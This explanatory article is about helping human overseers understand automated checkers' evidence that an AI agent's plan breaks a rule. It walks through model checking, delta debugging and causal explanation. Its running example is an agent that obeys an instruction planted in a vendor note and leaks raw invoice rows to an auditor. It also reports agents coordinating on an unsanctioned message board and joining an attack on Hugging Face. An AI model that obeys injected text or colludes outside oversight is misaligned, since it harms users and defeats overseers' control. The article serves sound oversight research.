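# Making automated evidence of an AI agent's unsafe plan understandable to human overseers

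## What does a checker report about an unsafe plan, and why is it hard to read?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing actions over many steps. In most current agents, a large language model reads the task and the results so far, then picks the next tool call, such as a search, a file edit, a payment or a message. Some of these actions are irreversible, so many deployments have a human overseer who decides whether a plan or action may go ahead, or judges it afterwards. Automated checkers help the overseer by comparing the agent's plan or recorded behaviour with a written rule. A checker that finds a breach can often return evidence of it, but that evidence may be a record of hundreds of steps or a tree of possible futures, and the overseer may have a minute or less to read it. Research on making such evidence readable began in hardware and software verification and now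 extends to language-model agents.

### Traces, specifications and counterexamples

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's or program's states, actions and observations. Some papers call it a trajectory. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), an agent's trace consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and excludes the model's internal reasoning.

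A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A checker can prove that a safety property fails with a finite run, because nothing that happens later can undo the bad event. To prove that a liveness property fails, it has to show an infinite run in which the good event never happens, typically as a finite opening followed by a loop.

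Model checking automatically searches every behaviour of a mathematical model for one that breaks a specification. The model is typically a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, transitions between states, and labels listing the facts that hold in each state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes how to model an agent this way. Each state captures the task's progress, the agent's memory and the history of tool calls. Each transition is an action, and the labels record safety-relevant facts, such as whether the agent has exceeded its budget.

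If the model breaks the specification, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a behaviour or set of behaviours that proves the violation. In the simplest case, this is a path from the starting state to a state where the specification fails. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 116 publications on how to explain counterexamples. It opens with a quote from Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, who called them "invaluable in debugging complex systems".

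Some checkers for agents are runtime monitors, which test a single trace against the rule, either during the run or afterwards. A monitor covers only what the agent did in that run, whereas a model checker also covers behaviour that the model allows but nobody has yet seen. Either can be wrong about the real system if the trace or model it checks omits something.

### An agent, an invoice table and an auditor

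The following case adapts a scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) and adds some routine steps. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the external auditor may receive only summary totals. Among other documents, the agent reads a vendor note in which an attacker has planted an instruction to include every row, and it follows the instruction.

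| Event | What the agent does | Does report.csv hold raw rows? | Has the auditor received raw rows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Opens the invoice table | No | No |
| e2 | Looks up exchange rates | No | No |
| e3 | Reads the vendor note with the planted instruction | No | No |
| e4 | Computes totals | No | No |
| e5 | Writes report.csv with the raw rows | Yes | No |
| e6 | Logs its progress | Yes | No |
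| e7 | Checks the file size | Yes | No |
| e8 | Sends report.csv to the approved auditor | Yes | Yes |

A checker might enforce the user's restriction as the rule "raw rows never go to the auditor". In linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events along a single run, this rule is written `G ¬sent_raw`. The basic statement `sent_raw` becomes true once raw rows have gone to the auditor, `¬` means "not", and `G`, short for "globally", means "now and at every later point".

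The state before e1 is s0, and the states after each event are s1 to s8. The run satisfies the formula only if `sent_raw` is false in all nine states. It is false in s0 to s7 and true in s8, so the run breaks the rule. The checker returns the whole path from s0 to s8, although only s8 contradicts the formula.

Yet an overseer who sees only e8 has no reason to refuse it. The agent has permission to use the mail tool, the auditor is on the list of approved recipients, and report.csv is an ordinary file name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. A transfer to a prohibited recipient, by contrast, is a local violation, visible in the call itself. Kekatos and colleagues give other cases where the danger depends on earlier events: a deletion that nobody approved, or a payment whose payee came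 from an untrustworthy source. In one of the recorded runs they replay, the agent calls a confirmation tool before it deletes, and their monitor correctly raises no alarm. It would raise one if the agent made the same deletion without the confirmation.

The full log gives the overseer all the missing facts, but the overseer must still notice that e1 brought in the raw rows, that e5 copied them into report.csv, and that e8 would send that file. The other five entries look just as important. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the trace, which consists of recorded items such as tool calls and messages, from the relations among those items, such as one file's derivation from another. A plain log may contain only the items. Lineage, a record of which data and files each file or message came from, adds the chain from the invoice table to report.csv to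 the auditor.

The planted note at e3 explains why the agent copied the rows, but the violation doesn't depend on it. The rule concerns only what reaches the auditor, so the agent would also have broken it by copying the rows through carelessness.

### Plan, pending action and finished run

A checker can examine the auditor case before the agent starts, when it proposes e8, or after the run ends. Dantas and colleagues sort 38 studies by this timing. Of these, 15 check before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards, while timing does not apply to the rest.

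Before execution, the checker examines a plan, which is a finite sequence of actions the agent intends to take. The overseer can reject it before any harm occurs. But the check needs the complete plan, and most of the surveyed methods that work at this stage need a finite workflow that someone has laid out in advance. A plan for the auditor task would probably be to open the table, compute totals, write the report and send it. Nothing in that plan breaks the rule, because the instruction to include every row arrives only at e3. To find the danger this early, a model checker would need a model in which a vendor note may contain instructions and the agent may follow them.

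A pending action is one that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. When e1 to e7 are on record and e8 is pending, a checker can combine the real history with the effect e8 would have, and the overseer can still stop e8. The check does not cover actions that the agent has yet to propose. At e5, for instance, it would have nothing to report under this rule, because writing raw rows to a local file does not send anything to anyone.

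Once a run has finished, the checker has the complete trace, but the overseer can no longer prevent e8. The overseer then has to find out what happened, who now has the data, and what needs repair, rather than decide whether the action may go ahead.

### Length, branching and formal terms

The evidence is hard to read because it is long, may branch, and answers a formally stated question that differs from the one the overseer is asking.

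People complained about the length of counterexamples well before language-model agents existed. Kaleeswaran and colleagues report that counterexamples are often cryptic and long, and that they include some states irrelevant to the error and, within states, some variables irrelevant to the rule. Counterexamples also do not mark the source of the error, so engineers look for it by hand.

Agents produce far longer records. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent's run on a machine-learning research project. The run included 554 tool calls by the main agent and 79 deployments of sub-agents. It generated 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. Reviewers have to connect distant events in such a transcript, and their time cannot grow in proportion to its length. Eight events contain 56 possible sets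 of three, including e1, e5 and e8, while 554 calls contain about 28 million. Nobody checks every set, but a reader without a lead can easily miss a connection that looks obvious afterwards.

An incident can produce even more evidence to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, which involved more than 70,000 messages and files and over a thousand transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

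A violation is also harder to show when the rule concerns more than one run. Suppose the user also requires that the agent always be able to finish the job properly, with the auditor holding only the totals. In computation tree logic, a language for rules about branching futures, this is `AG EF done`: from every state the agent can reach (`AG`), some continuation leads to a state where the job is properly done (`EF done`). Sending the raw rows breaks this rule because the auditor cannot un-receive them. To prove this, the evidence must show that no continuation after e8 reaches `done`, so the run from e1 to e8 is not enough. Rensink (2026), in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, observes that a full account of such a failure generally needs part of the model's branching structure, whereas a linear-time rule needs only a single trace, and that pictures of the structure help people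 only when the model is small. Rules about probability raise a similar difficulty because, according to Debbi, a counterexample to such a rule is a set of paths that together exceed the permitted probability, even if each path alone is unlikely.

Even a rule about single runs can have more counterexamples than anyone could inspect one by one. Many of them show the same type of violation, as *Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) points out. In the auditor case, the agent might swap e6 and e7, or skip one or both, which makes five different runs with the same violation.

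The gap in language is easy to underrate because a formula such as `G ¬sent_raw` looks simple once someone has explained it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can use such formulas to validate an agent's behaviour. Each of their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, judged in 30 cases whether a specification guaranteed that the agent's team would win a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They tended to answer yes, so they were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and the researchers detected no benefit from replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree.

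Those participants were judging rules in a game, not counterexamples on an approval screen, so the 45% does not carry over to overseers of agents. The direction of the errors is more worrying than the number, because an overseer who wrongly approves a plan lets the harm through. Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) found common misconceptions about linear temporal logic among students of formal methods and researchers who knew the notation.

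Translation can also fail when the user's instruction is turned into a formula. "Summary totals only" forbids sending anything else, but `G ¬sent_raw` forbids only sending raw rows. If the agent sent the auditor the vendors' bank details, the formula would still hold, but the user could rightly object.

### What counts as a correct judgment

An overseer who understands a violation still has to decide what to do about it. In the auditor case, an overseer understands the violation if they can explain that report.csv contains rows from the invoice table and that e8 would send them to someone entitled only to totals. The overseer could then refuse the send, have the agent rebuild the file with totals alone, ask the user whether the auditor may see the rows after all, or shut the agent down because it takes orders from vendor notes. Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe counterexamples as symptoms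 of faults. Here the fault is that the agent obeys text it found in a document, and only removing the rows from the file would leave that fault in place.

Feeling that you understand something doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a new interface helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

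At an approval point, a correct judgment refuses an action that breaks the user's rule and approves one that does not, whatever the checker's verdict, because checkers raise false alarms. If the agent had written only the totals at e5, approval would be correct at e8, but a checker that treated everything derived from the invoice table as raw data would still raise an alarm, because totals derive from raw rows.

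Checkers raise false alarms often enough to matter. When Kekatos and colleagues ran five generic rules over recorded agent runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs, because legitimate tasks also involve sending mail and moving money. The researchers consider the rules precise enough to sort cases for human review, but not to block actions. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks lineage and compares it with the user's own restriction, did better. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts at 5 of 120 harmless checkpoints. Violations may be much rarer in real use than in these test sets. If one case in a hundred were unsafe and the same rates held, about 2% of the generic rules' alarms and 18% of the lineage monitor's would be genuine.

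A fair measure of oversight therefore has to count both kinds of error. The unsafe approval rate is the share of rule-breaking proposals that overseers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals that they approve. An overseer who refuses everything scores 0% on both, while one who rubber-stamps everything, approving without a check that could have changed the decision, scores 100% on both. Hossain and colleagues use these two rates in a study of approval screens. Their monitor also returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, as a verdict separate from "allowed" and "violation". An overseer who receives an "unknown" has no grounds for alarm or reassurance, and should look for the missing evidence before deciding.

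## How can a long failing run be cut down to the events that matter?

Three of the eight events in the auditor case are enough to show the violation: the agent opens the invoice table (e1), writes the raw rows to report.csv (e5) and sends the file (e8). A program can find such a short version by searching a model for a shorter run that breaks the rule, by deleting events from the recorded run as long as the violation remains, or by keeping only the facts that make the formula false. These methods can keep different details, and they sometimes drop ones that matter to the overseer.

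### Searching for the shortest counterexample

Depth-first search follows one path through the model as far as it goes before trying another, and it reports the first violation it finds, however long the path. Breadth-first search visits every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. For a rule such as `G ¬sent_raw`, no bad state is closer to the start than the first one breadth-first search finds, so the path to that state is a shortest counterexample.

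The main drawback is memory use. An agent with ten possible actions at every step has 100 million possible sequences of eight actions. Many of them lead to the same states, but the checker still has to store every distinct state it reaches.

Counterexamples to rules that only an infinite run can break are harder to shorten, because the checker has to minimise the combined length of the opening and the loop. The model checker SPIN looks for such loops with two nested depth-first searches. The first finds a state that the loop must contain, and the second looks for a way back to it. Debbi notes that this approach cannot guarantee a minimal counterexample. *Minimization of Counterexamples in SPIN* (Gastin, Moro and Zeitoun, 2004) gives an algorithm that does guarantee one and uses no more memory than SPIN, but it revisits more states, and its running time can grow exponentially. *Minimal Counterexample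 Generation for SPIN* (Gastin and Moro, 2007) replaces it with nested breadth-first searches that take O(n² log n) time and linear memory, where n is the size of the model. If the loop has to visit several different sets of states, finding the shortest counterexample is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

The events in the shortest run depend on the model. If the model allows the agent to write raw rows at any time after it opens the table, breadth-first search returns three steps: open, write, send. If the agent in the model writes raw rows only after reading an instruction to do so, the shortest run also includes the vendor note. Either run may never have taken place. This doesn't matter when the overseer is judging a plan, but someone investigating a finished run needs to know about the events in the log. Even the shortest run can be too long to read. Baier, Klatt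 and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* that counterexamples can remain very long despite techniques for shortening them.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging takes a recorded failure and removes parts of it. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, applied it to inputs that crash programs. In their best-known case, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the method reduced these to 3. It also cut an 896-line web page to the single line responsible. The two reductions took a total of 139 automated tests and 35 minutes on a computer of the time.

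The method needs an automatic test that reports whether the failure occurred, did not occur, or could not be determined, for instance because the shortened input was invalid. The full input must fail and the empty input must pass. The algorithm, called ddmin, keeps a current list of parts and a number n, which starts at 2:

1. Split the list into n chunks of roughly equal size and test each chunk alone. If one fails, it becomes the new list, and n goes back to 2.
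2. If no chunk fails, leave out one chunk at a time and test the rest. If what remains still fails, it becomes the new list, and n drops by one, but never below 2.
3. If that does not work either, double n, up to the number of parts left, and return to step 1.
4. Stop when every chunk is a single part and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

In the auditor case, the parts are the eight recorded actions. A fixed script replays the chosen actions in their original order on a copy of the system. The copy has a dummy mailbox so that tests that reproduce the failure don't send the rows to the auditor again. The script stores e5 as a command that copies the opened rows into report.csv. An action whose input is missing has no effect. A test counts as a failure if raw rows reach the dummy mailbox, which requires e1, e5 and e8.

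| Test | Actions replayed | Do raw rows reach the mailbox? | What ddmin does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e1 e2 e3 e4 | No | Tests the other half |
| 2 | e5 e6 e7 e8 | No | Splits the list into four pairs |
| 3 | e1 e2 | No | Tests the next pair |
| 4 | e3 e4 | No | Tests the next pair |
| 5 | e5 e6 | No | Tests the next pair |
| 6 | e7 e8 | No | Leaves out one pair at a time |
| 7 | e3 e4 e5 e6 e7 e8 | No | Puts e1 and e2 back |
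| 8 | e1 e2 e5 e6 e7 e8 | **Yes** | Removes e3 and e4 for good |
| 9 | e1 e2 e7 e8 | No | Puts e5 and e6 back |
| 10 | e1 e2 e5 e6 | No | Splits the list into single actions |
| 11–16 | e1, e2, e5, e6, e7 and e8, each alone | No, in all six | Leaves out one action at a time |
| 17 | e2 e5 e6 e7 e8 | No | Puts e1 back |
| 18 | e1 e5 e6 e7 e8 | **Yes** | Removes e2 |
| 19 | e1 e6 e7 e8 | No | Puts e5 back |
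| 20 | e1 e5 e7 e8 | **Yes** | Removes e6 |
| 21 | e5 e7 e8 | No | Puts e1 back |
| 22 | e1 e7 e8 | No | Puts e5 back |
| 23 | e1 e5 e8 | **Yes** | Removes e7 |
| 24 | e5 e8 | No | Puts e1 back |
| 25 | e1 e8 | No | Puts e5 back |
| 26 | e1 e5 | No | Stops with e1, e5 and e8 |

The table omits repeats of tests ddmin has already run. ddmin used 26 tests, while testing every subset of the eight actions would take 256. Hildebrandt and Zeller prove that ddmin never needs more than 3n + n² tests for n parts, or 88 here. If a single part is responsible and every subset containing it fails, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or 6 here.

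A simpler method would have needed fewer tests on this small example. Trying to delete each action once, from e1 to e8, takes eight tests and gives the same answer, because adding actions never undoes this violation. Deleting large chunks helps in long runs, where one test can discard hundreds of irrelevant actions.

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) later extended the method to isolate the difference between a case that passes and one that fails. In the auditor example, e1 and e5 together pass, and adding e8 makes the run fail. The difference is the send, which is the action an overseer could still stop.

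### The planted note disappears

Test 8 removes the vendor note and the computation of totals. The script does not need the note because it copies the rows whether or not anything prompts it to. The three remaining events therefore show how the rows reached the auditor, but not why the agent copied them.

An overseer who sees only these events might attribute the violation to carelessness and never look for the note. To test whether the note mattered, someone would have to remove it and let the agent choose its next actions, rather than replay a script.

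The way the log stores an action also affects which events survive. Suppose the log had recorded e5 as a write command containing the text of every row. The script could then create the file without opening the invoice table, and ddmin would remove e1 as well. The overseer would see the agent write some rows and send them, but not where they came from.

Some failures are omissions, so no set of recorded actions is responsible for them. If the rule were that the auditor must receive the totals by Friday, an empty script would break it too, which violates ddmin's requirement that the empty input pass. An overseer needs different evidence for omissions, such as the point at which the agent could have sent the totals but did something else.

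### Facts that suffice and facts that would have to change

A shortened list of events can still include many irrelevant details about each state. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, select individual facts instead. Each fact records whether a statement is true or false at one moment of the trace.

They define two kinds of explanation for a trace π that breaks a formula φ:

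- A **sufficient explanation** (their term is abductive) is a set of facts that guarantees the violation. Every trace of the same length that agrees with π on these facts also breaks φ, whatever else happens in it.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a set of facts whose change could have avoided the violation. If all other facts stay as they are in π, some choice of values for these makes φ true.

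Both must be minimal, so no smaller set inside them would do.

For `G ¬sent_raw`, both explanations consist of the same fact, that `sent_raw` is true in s8. This is correct but nearly useless to an overseer, because it only restates the violation. The method explains why the formula is false on this trace. Its input doesn't describe how one state leads to the next, so the method allows every conceivable trace of the right length, including those where raw rows reach the auditor without anyone having written a file.

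A rule that mentions the earlier events, such as `¬F(open ∧ F(write_raw ∧ F send))`, gives a more useful result. Here `F` means "now or at some later point", so the rule forbids the agent from opening the table, then writing raw rows to the file, then sending the file. The sufficient explanation now contains `open` at s1, `write_raw` at s5 and `send` at s8, which match the events that ddmin kept. Each of these three facts is also a contrastive explanation on its own, because changing any one of them would have satisfied the rule.

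Sufficient and contrastive explanations are related by what logicians call hitting-set duality. Each sufficient explanation is a minimal set of facts that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. If a set of locked facts included none from some contrastive explanation, one could satisfy the rule by changing the facts in that explanation, so the locked facts would not guarantee the violation.

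The difference between sufficient and contrastive explanations matters most when a run breaks a rule in more than one way. Fionda and colleagues describe a delivery robot that must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. In a two-step trace, requests arrive at both steps, the battery is low at the second, and the robot neither delivers nor charges. The low battery at the second step is a sufficient explanation by itself, since no time remains to charge, but it leaves out the unserved requests. Every contrastive explanation must cover both problems, because the rule holds only if both are fixed.

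A checker that has a model of the system can trace a failure back through the facts that led to it. *CIll* (2026), a tool in which a language model diagnoses traces from a model checker, uses a solver to find which facts of one state are enough to force the next state, and discards the rest. The language model can still request other facts from the trace when it needs them. In the auditor case, this method would start from the raw rows reaching the auditor at s8, find that report.csv held raw rows at s7, and follow them back to the open table at s4. It would not need a rule that lists these events.

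### More than one minimal set

A run can contain several minimal sets of events, and a method that returns only one may hide the others. Suppose the agent adds a ninth action, e9, which shares the invoice table itself with the auditor. The rows now reach the auditor by two routes, so {e1, e5, e8} and {e9} are each enough to break the rule. Both sets are minimal, because neither contains a smaller set that breaks the rule, although {e9} has fewer events. Preventing the violation would have required changing e9 and at least one of e1, e5 and e8.

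ddmin would return only e9 from these nine actions, because the half of the list that contains e9 fails by itself. An overseer who saw only this result might revoke access to the table but leave the mailed file with the auditor. The contrastive sets would help prevent this mistake, because every set includes an event from each route.

Real traces often have far more than two minimal sets. Fionda and colleagues tried to list every explanation for 3,422 cases from six real-world event logs and finished 1,053 of them before the time limit. Among those, the median number of sufficient explanations ranged from 12 to 177 depending on the log, although a typical explanation contained only four to six facts. The number of solver calls needed to find one explanation grows only linearly with the number of facts, but listing every explanation can be infeasible. A display that shows one explanation should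 therefore at least indicate whether the checker looked for others. The extra sets may also be useful. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes finding several different minimal sets of documents behind a language model's answer to measure how much redundant support the answer has.

The ddmin guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. Hildebrandt and Zeller call a failing set minimal if no smaller subset of it fails, and 1-minimal if removing any single part makes the failure disappear. Their algorithm guarantees only 1-minimality, because checking that a set is minimal may require testing every subset. Suppose a command toggles the masking of raw values, and the agent runs it twice before e5. Removing one of the two commands leaves masking on and prevents the violation, so a list with e1, both commands, e5 and e8 is 1-minimal. But removing both leaves e1, e5 and e8, which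 still break the rule. An overseer who took "nothing can be removed" literally would wrongly conclude that the masking commands contributed to the leak.

### When the same test gives different results

Unlike a fixed script with deterministic tools, a language-model agent may obey the planted note in one run and ignore it in the next. Suppose it obeys half the time, and ddmin tests a shortened run that still contains everything needed to cause the violation. A single test would miss the violation half the time, and ddmin would then put back events it could have removed. Running the test five times reduces the chance of a miss to about 3%.

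More repeats create the opposite problem if one violation is enough to accept a shortened run. A shortened run that breaks the rule only one time in thirty has a 64% chance of breaking it at least once in thirty tests. The checker therefore has to compare how often the original and shortened runs break the rule.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, cut down failing runs of an elevator system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a learned model that turns random noise into actions. Their basic method runs each shortened candidate 30 times and groups similar failures. It accepts the candidate if the chosen failure still occurs about as often and statistical tests detect no difference in its measured characteristics. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, a candidate would have to fail in at least 12 to meet the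 frequency threshold. The researchers do not claim that their results are even 1-minimal, and they acknowledge that the statistical tests may miss differences when few runs fail.

At 30 runs per test, the 26 tests in the auditor example would take 780 runs. Valle and colleagues use fewer runs by first screening each candidate with a single run. They repeat the test only later, and go back to an earlier version if the reduction does not hold up. They also found that the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which they attribute to removing segments that added incidental randomness. This helps engineers study a failure, but an overseer should not treat the failure rate of a shortened run as the risk of the original task.

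### Shortening the runs of language-model agents

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to the traces of 298 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix software bugs. A second language model proposed which steps to keep, and the researchers replayed those steps in a fresh copy of the environment. They accepted a shorter version only if exactly the same tests failed as in the full run. This method found an acceptable shorter version for 78.9% of the traces, and the median failed trace shrank from 129 steps to 8.

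Having a language model propose the steps avoids much of the search. With 129 steps, ddmin can need up to 17,028 tests, whereas the model's first proposal succeeded for 68.8% of the traces. The acceptance rule establishes that the kept steps are enough to reproduce the failure, but not that each is necessary. The agent also continued on its own after the last kept step, so chance could still influence the result. In 5 of the 235 accepted reductions, none of the agent's edits remained. The software tests still failed because the bug had not been fixed, which is the problem of omissions again.

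Requiring the shortened run to reproduce the same failure made a difference in one trace of 103 steps, where the agent's work failed 14 software tests. The first proposal kept 8 steps and the second kept 12, but each reproduced only 5 of the 14 failures, so Wang, Ge and colleagues rejected them. A different selection of 12 steps reproduced all 14. A checker for the auditor case must likewise test for the leak specifically. If it accepted any rule breach, the shortened run might show only a minor breach and omit the leak.

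The points at which an agent received feedback can also guide the search. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes unnecessary edits from successful bug fixes, checking that the shortened fix still works. It groups the edits an agent made between one round of feedback and the next and tries to remove whole groups first, then files, then single edits. In one Linux repair, the agent had changed 21 lines over three rounds, and only 3 were necessary. The method needs about half as many validation runs as delta debugging because edits made in the same round often depend on one another.

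Mathai and colleagues also asked agents to shorten their own fixes. Depending on the setup, 3.8% to 44.9% of the results either no longer behaved like the original or were longer than it. A language model can make good guesses about which steps matter, but an overseer has reason to rely on a shortened trace only if someone has replayed it and seen the same violation.

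## How can a checker say which events caused the violation?

A shortened run contains enough events to reproduce a violation, but an overseer may also want to know what would have prevented it. A checker can look for a similar run without the violation and compare the two. It can also change facts in the recorded run and check whether the violation would still have happened.

### The nearest run that succeeds

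*Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (Groce, 2004) describes `explain`, a tool for C programs that takes the comparison approach. A model checker first finds a failing run. The tool then searches for the most similar run that satisfies the specification and shows the user where the two differ.

The distance between the two runs is the number of variables with different values:

`d(a,b) = Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(n)`

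`Δ(i)` is 0 if variable i has the same value in both runs, and 1 otherwise. Each assignment in the program counts as a separate variable, including assignments on branches that a run skips, so every run has the same variables to compare.

Groce takes the justification from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causes by comparing the actual world with the most similar possible worlds. With runs in place of worlds, an effect e is causally dependent on c in run a if both are true of a, and some run b that has neither is closer to a than any run b′ that has e without c:

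`min{d(a,b) : b has neither c nor e} < min{d(a,b′) : b′ has e but not c}`

Groce proves that the violation depends, in this sense, on the differences between a and its nearest successful run, taken together.

The example program minmax.c should store the smallest of three inputs in `least` and the largest in `most`. Its mistake is on line 11, which runs when the second input is smaller than `least`. The line should copy that input into `least`, but copies it into `most`. The specification on line 14 requires that `least` not exceed `most`.

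| Value | Failing run | Nearest successful run |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 2,147,483,618 | Same |
| Second input | 1,073,741,792 | Same |
| Third input | 2,147,483,615 | **0** |
| Value line 9 would copy into `most` | 2,147,483,615 | **0** |
| `most` after line 11 | 1,073,741,792 | Same |
| Value line 13 copies into `least` | 2,147,483,615 | **0** |
| Final value of `least` | 2,147,483,615 | **0** |

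Changing one input changes four of the 17 values. Line 9 does not execute in either run, so its value has no effect. The changes to `least` are the useful clue. In the successful run, the third input is the smallest, and line 13 correctly copies it into `least`. In the failing run, the second input is the smallest, but it is never copied into `least`. A programmer who asks why will arrive at line 11, although that line is not among the differences.

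Longer lists of differences need a further step, because changing an input alters every value computed from it, including values the specification doesn't depend on. In another of Groce's examples, setting one input to 0 lowers a from 12 to 6, b from 12 to 7 and c from 9 to 5, but the specification requires only that a or b be below 10. Groce's slicing step searches for the smallest set of differences that still satisfies the specification, letting the other values revert to what they were in the failing run. This removes the change to c and the change to either a or b, since only one of those two is needed. This mix of old and new values may not be a possible run of the program, so the tool shows only the remaining differences.

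The nearest successful run may avoid the violation without showing what caused it. Groce tested the tool on aircraft collision-avoidance code in which someone had replaced a "greater than or equal" comparison with "greater than". The specification had the form "if P, then not Q". The nearest successful run changed an input so that P was false, which satisfies the specification but does not explain why Q was true. Groce then added an assumption that P was true, and the first changed calculation in the new explanation was on the faulty line.

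Four of the five faulty versions in this test needed an added assumption. With these assumptions, a reader who could recognise a faulty line on sight could have skipped at least 88% of the program, compared with 35% to 51% when starting from the raw counterexample. But someone has to know what to assume, and Groce, Kroening and Lerda acknowledge in *Understanding Counterexamples with explain* that the user needs to know the program and the specification to guide the tool.

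The auditor case has the same problem. Suppose that in the model the agent can choose only what to write at e5 and whether to send the file at e8. Suppose also that the distance counts differences in the eight events and the two yes/no columns of the table. If the agent does not send the file, two values change, e8 and whether the auditor has raw rows. If the agent writes totals at e5, six values change, because report.csv then has different contents in four later states. The nearest successful run is therefore the one where the auditor gets nothing. This distance favours late changes because early ones affect more of what follows. If the user adds the assumption that the auditor must receive the report, only the run with totals remains, and it shows what the agent should have done.

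The choice of nearest run can also be arbitrary, since many may be equally close. An earlier method, from Groce and Visser's *What Went Wrong* (2003), compares sets of runs. It collects failing and successful runs that reach the same point in the program, and looks for steps that occur in every failing run and no successful one. In a Java program that tried to release a lock it did not hold, comparing two failing and two successful runs narrowed the candidates to three steps, one of which was the misplaced line. In the auditor case, comparing runs that reach the send would single out e5, because successful runs also open the table and send a report but don't put raw rows in the report.

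### When either of two events would have been enough

Suppose the agent also pastes the raw rows into the text of its message, so the auditor receives them twice. Under the but-for test, which courts use, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The auditor would still have received the rows in the text if the attachment had contained only totals, and in the attachment if the text had left them out. Neither copy therefore counts as a cause under the test, although the rows reached the auditor only through these two copies.

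Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this by applying the but-for test under a contingency, in which some other facts have chosen values. They published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. All three versions start from a causal model M, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values, and a context u, which fixes the background conditions. For the auditor case, one equation is enough:

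`leak = open ∧ send ∧ (file ∨ text)`

The variables on the right record whether the agent opened the table, sent the message, put raw rows in the attached file, and put raw rows in the text. All four are 1 (true) in the actual run.

In the 2001 version, `X=x` is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions. The notation `[X←x′]φ` means that φ would hold if someone set X to x′.

- AC1: Both the cause and the outcome actually happened, or `(M,u) ⊨ X=x ∧ φ`.
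- AC2: The variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, such that some values x′ and w satisfy two requirements:
  - (a) Under the contingency, changing X prevents the outcome: `(M,u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ`.
  - (b) The contingency does not prevent the outcome by itself. If X keeps its actual value, φ still holds, even after resetting any subset Z′ of Z to its actual values z: `(M,u) ⊨ [X←x, W←w, Z′←z]φ`.
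- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The 2005 version strengthens AC2(b) by requiring that the outcome also persist when only part of the contingency applies.

We test the attachment by taking `file` as X and setting `text` to 0 as the contingency. The leak still happens when `file` is 1 but not when it is 0, so the attachment is a cause. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the message text is also a cause.

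Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend this yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this event alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's voters has degree 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

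| Fact in the auditor case | Other changes needed first | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the invoice table | 0 | 1 |
| It puts raw rows in the attachment | 1 | 1/2 |
| It puts raw rows in the message text | 1 | 1/2 |
| It sends the message | 0 | 1 |
| It looks up exchange rates | Not a cause | 0 |

These numbers add up to 3, so they are not shares of the fault, though an overseer could easily misread them that way. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree does not behave like a probability. The 1/2 means that correcting this copy alone will not help, because one other thing also has to change.

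Halpern's 2015 version restricts contingencies to holding other variables at their actual values, which makes AC2(b) unnecessary. It no longer allows setting `text` to 0, because `text` was actually 1, so neither copy is a cause by itself. The cause is the pair `file=1 ∧ text=1`. Opening the table and sending the message are still causes on their own.

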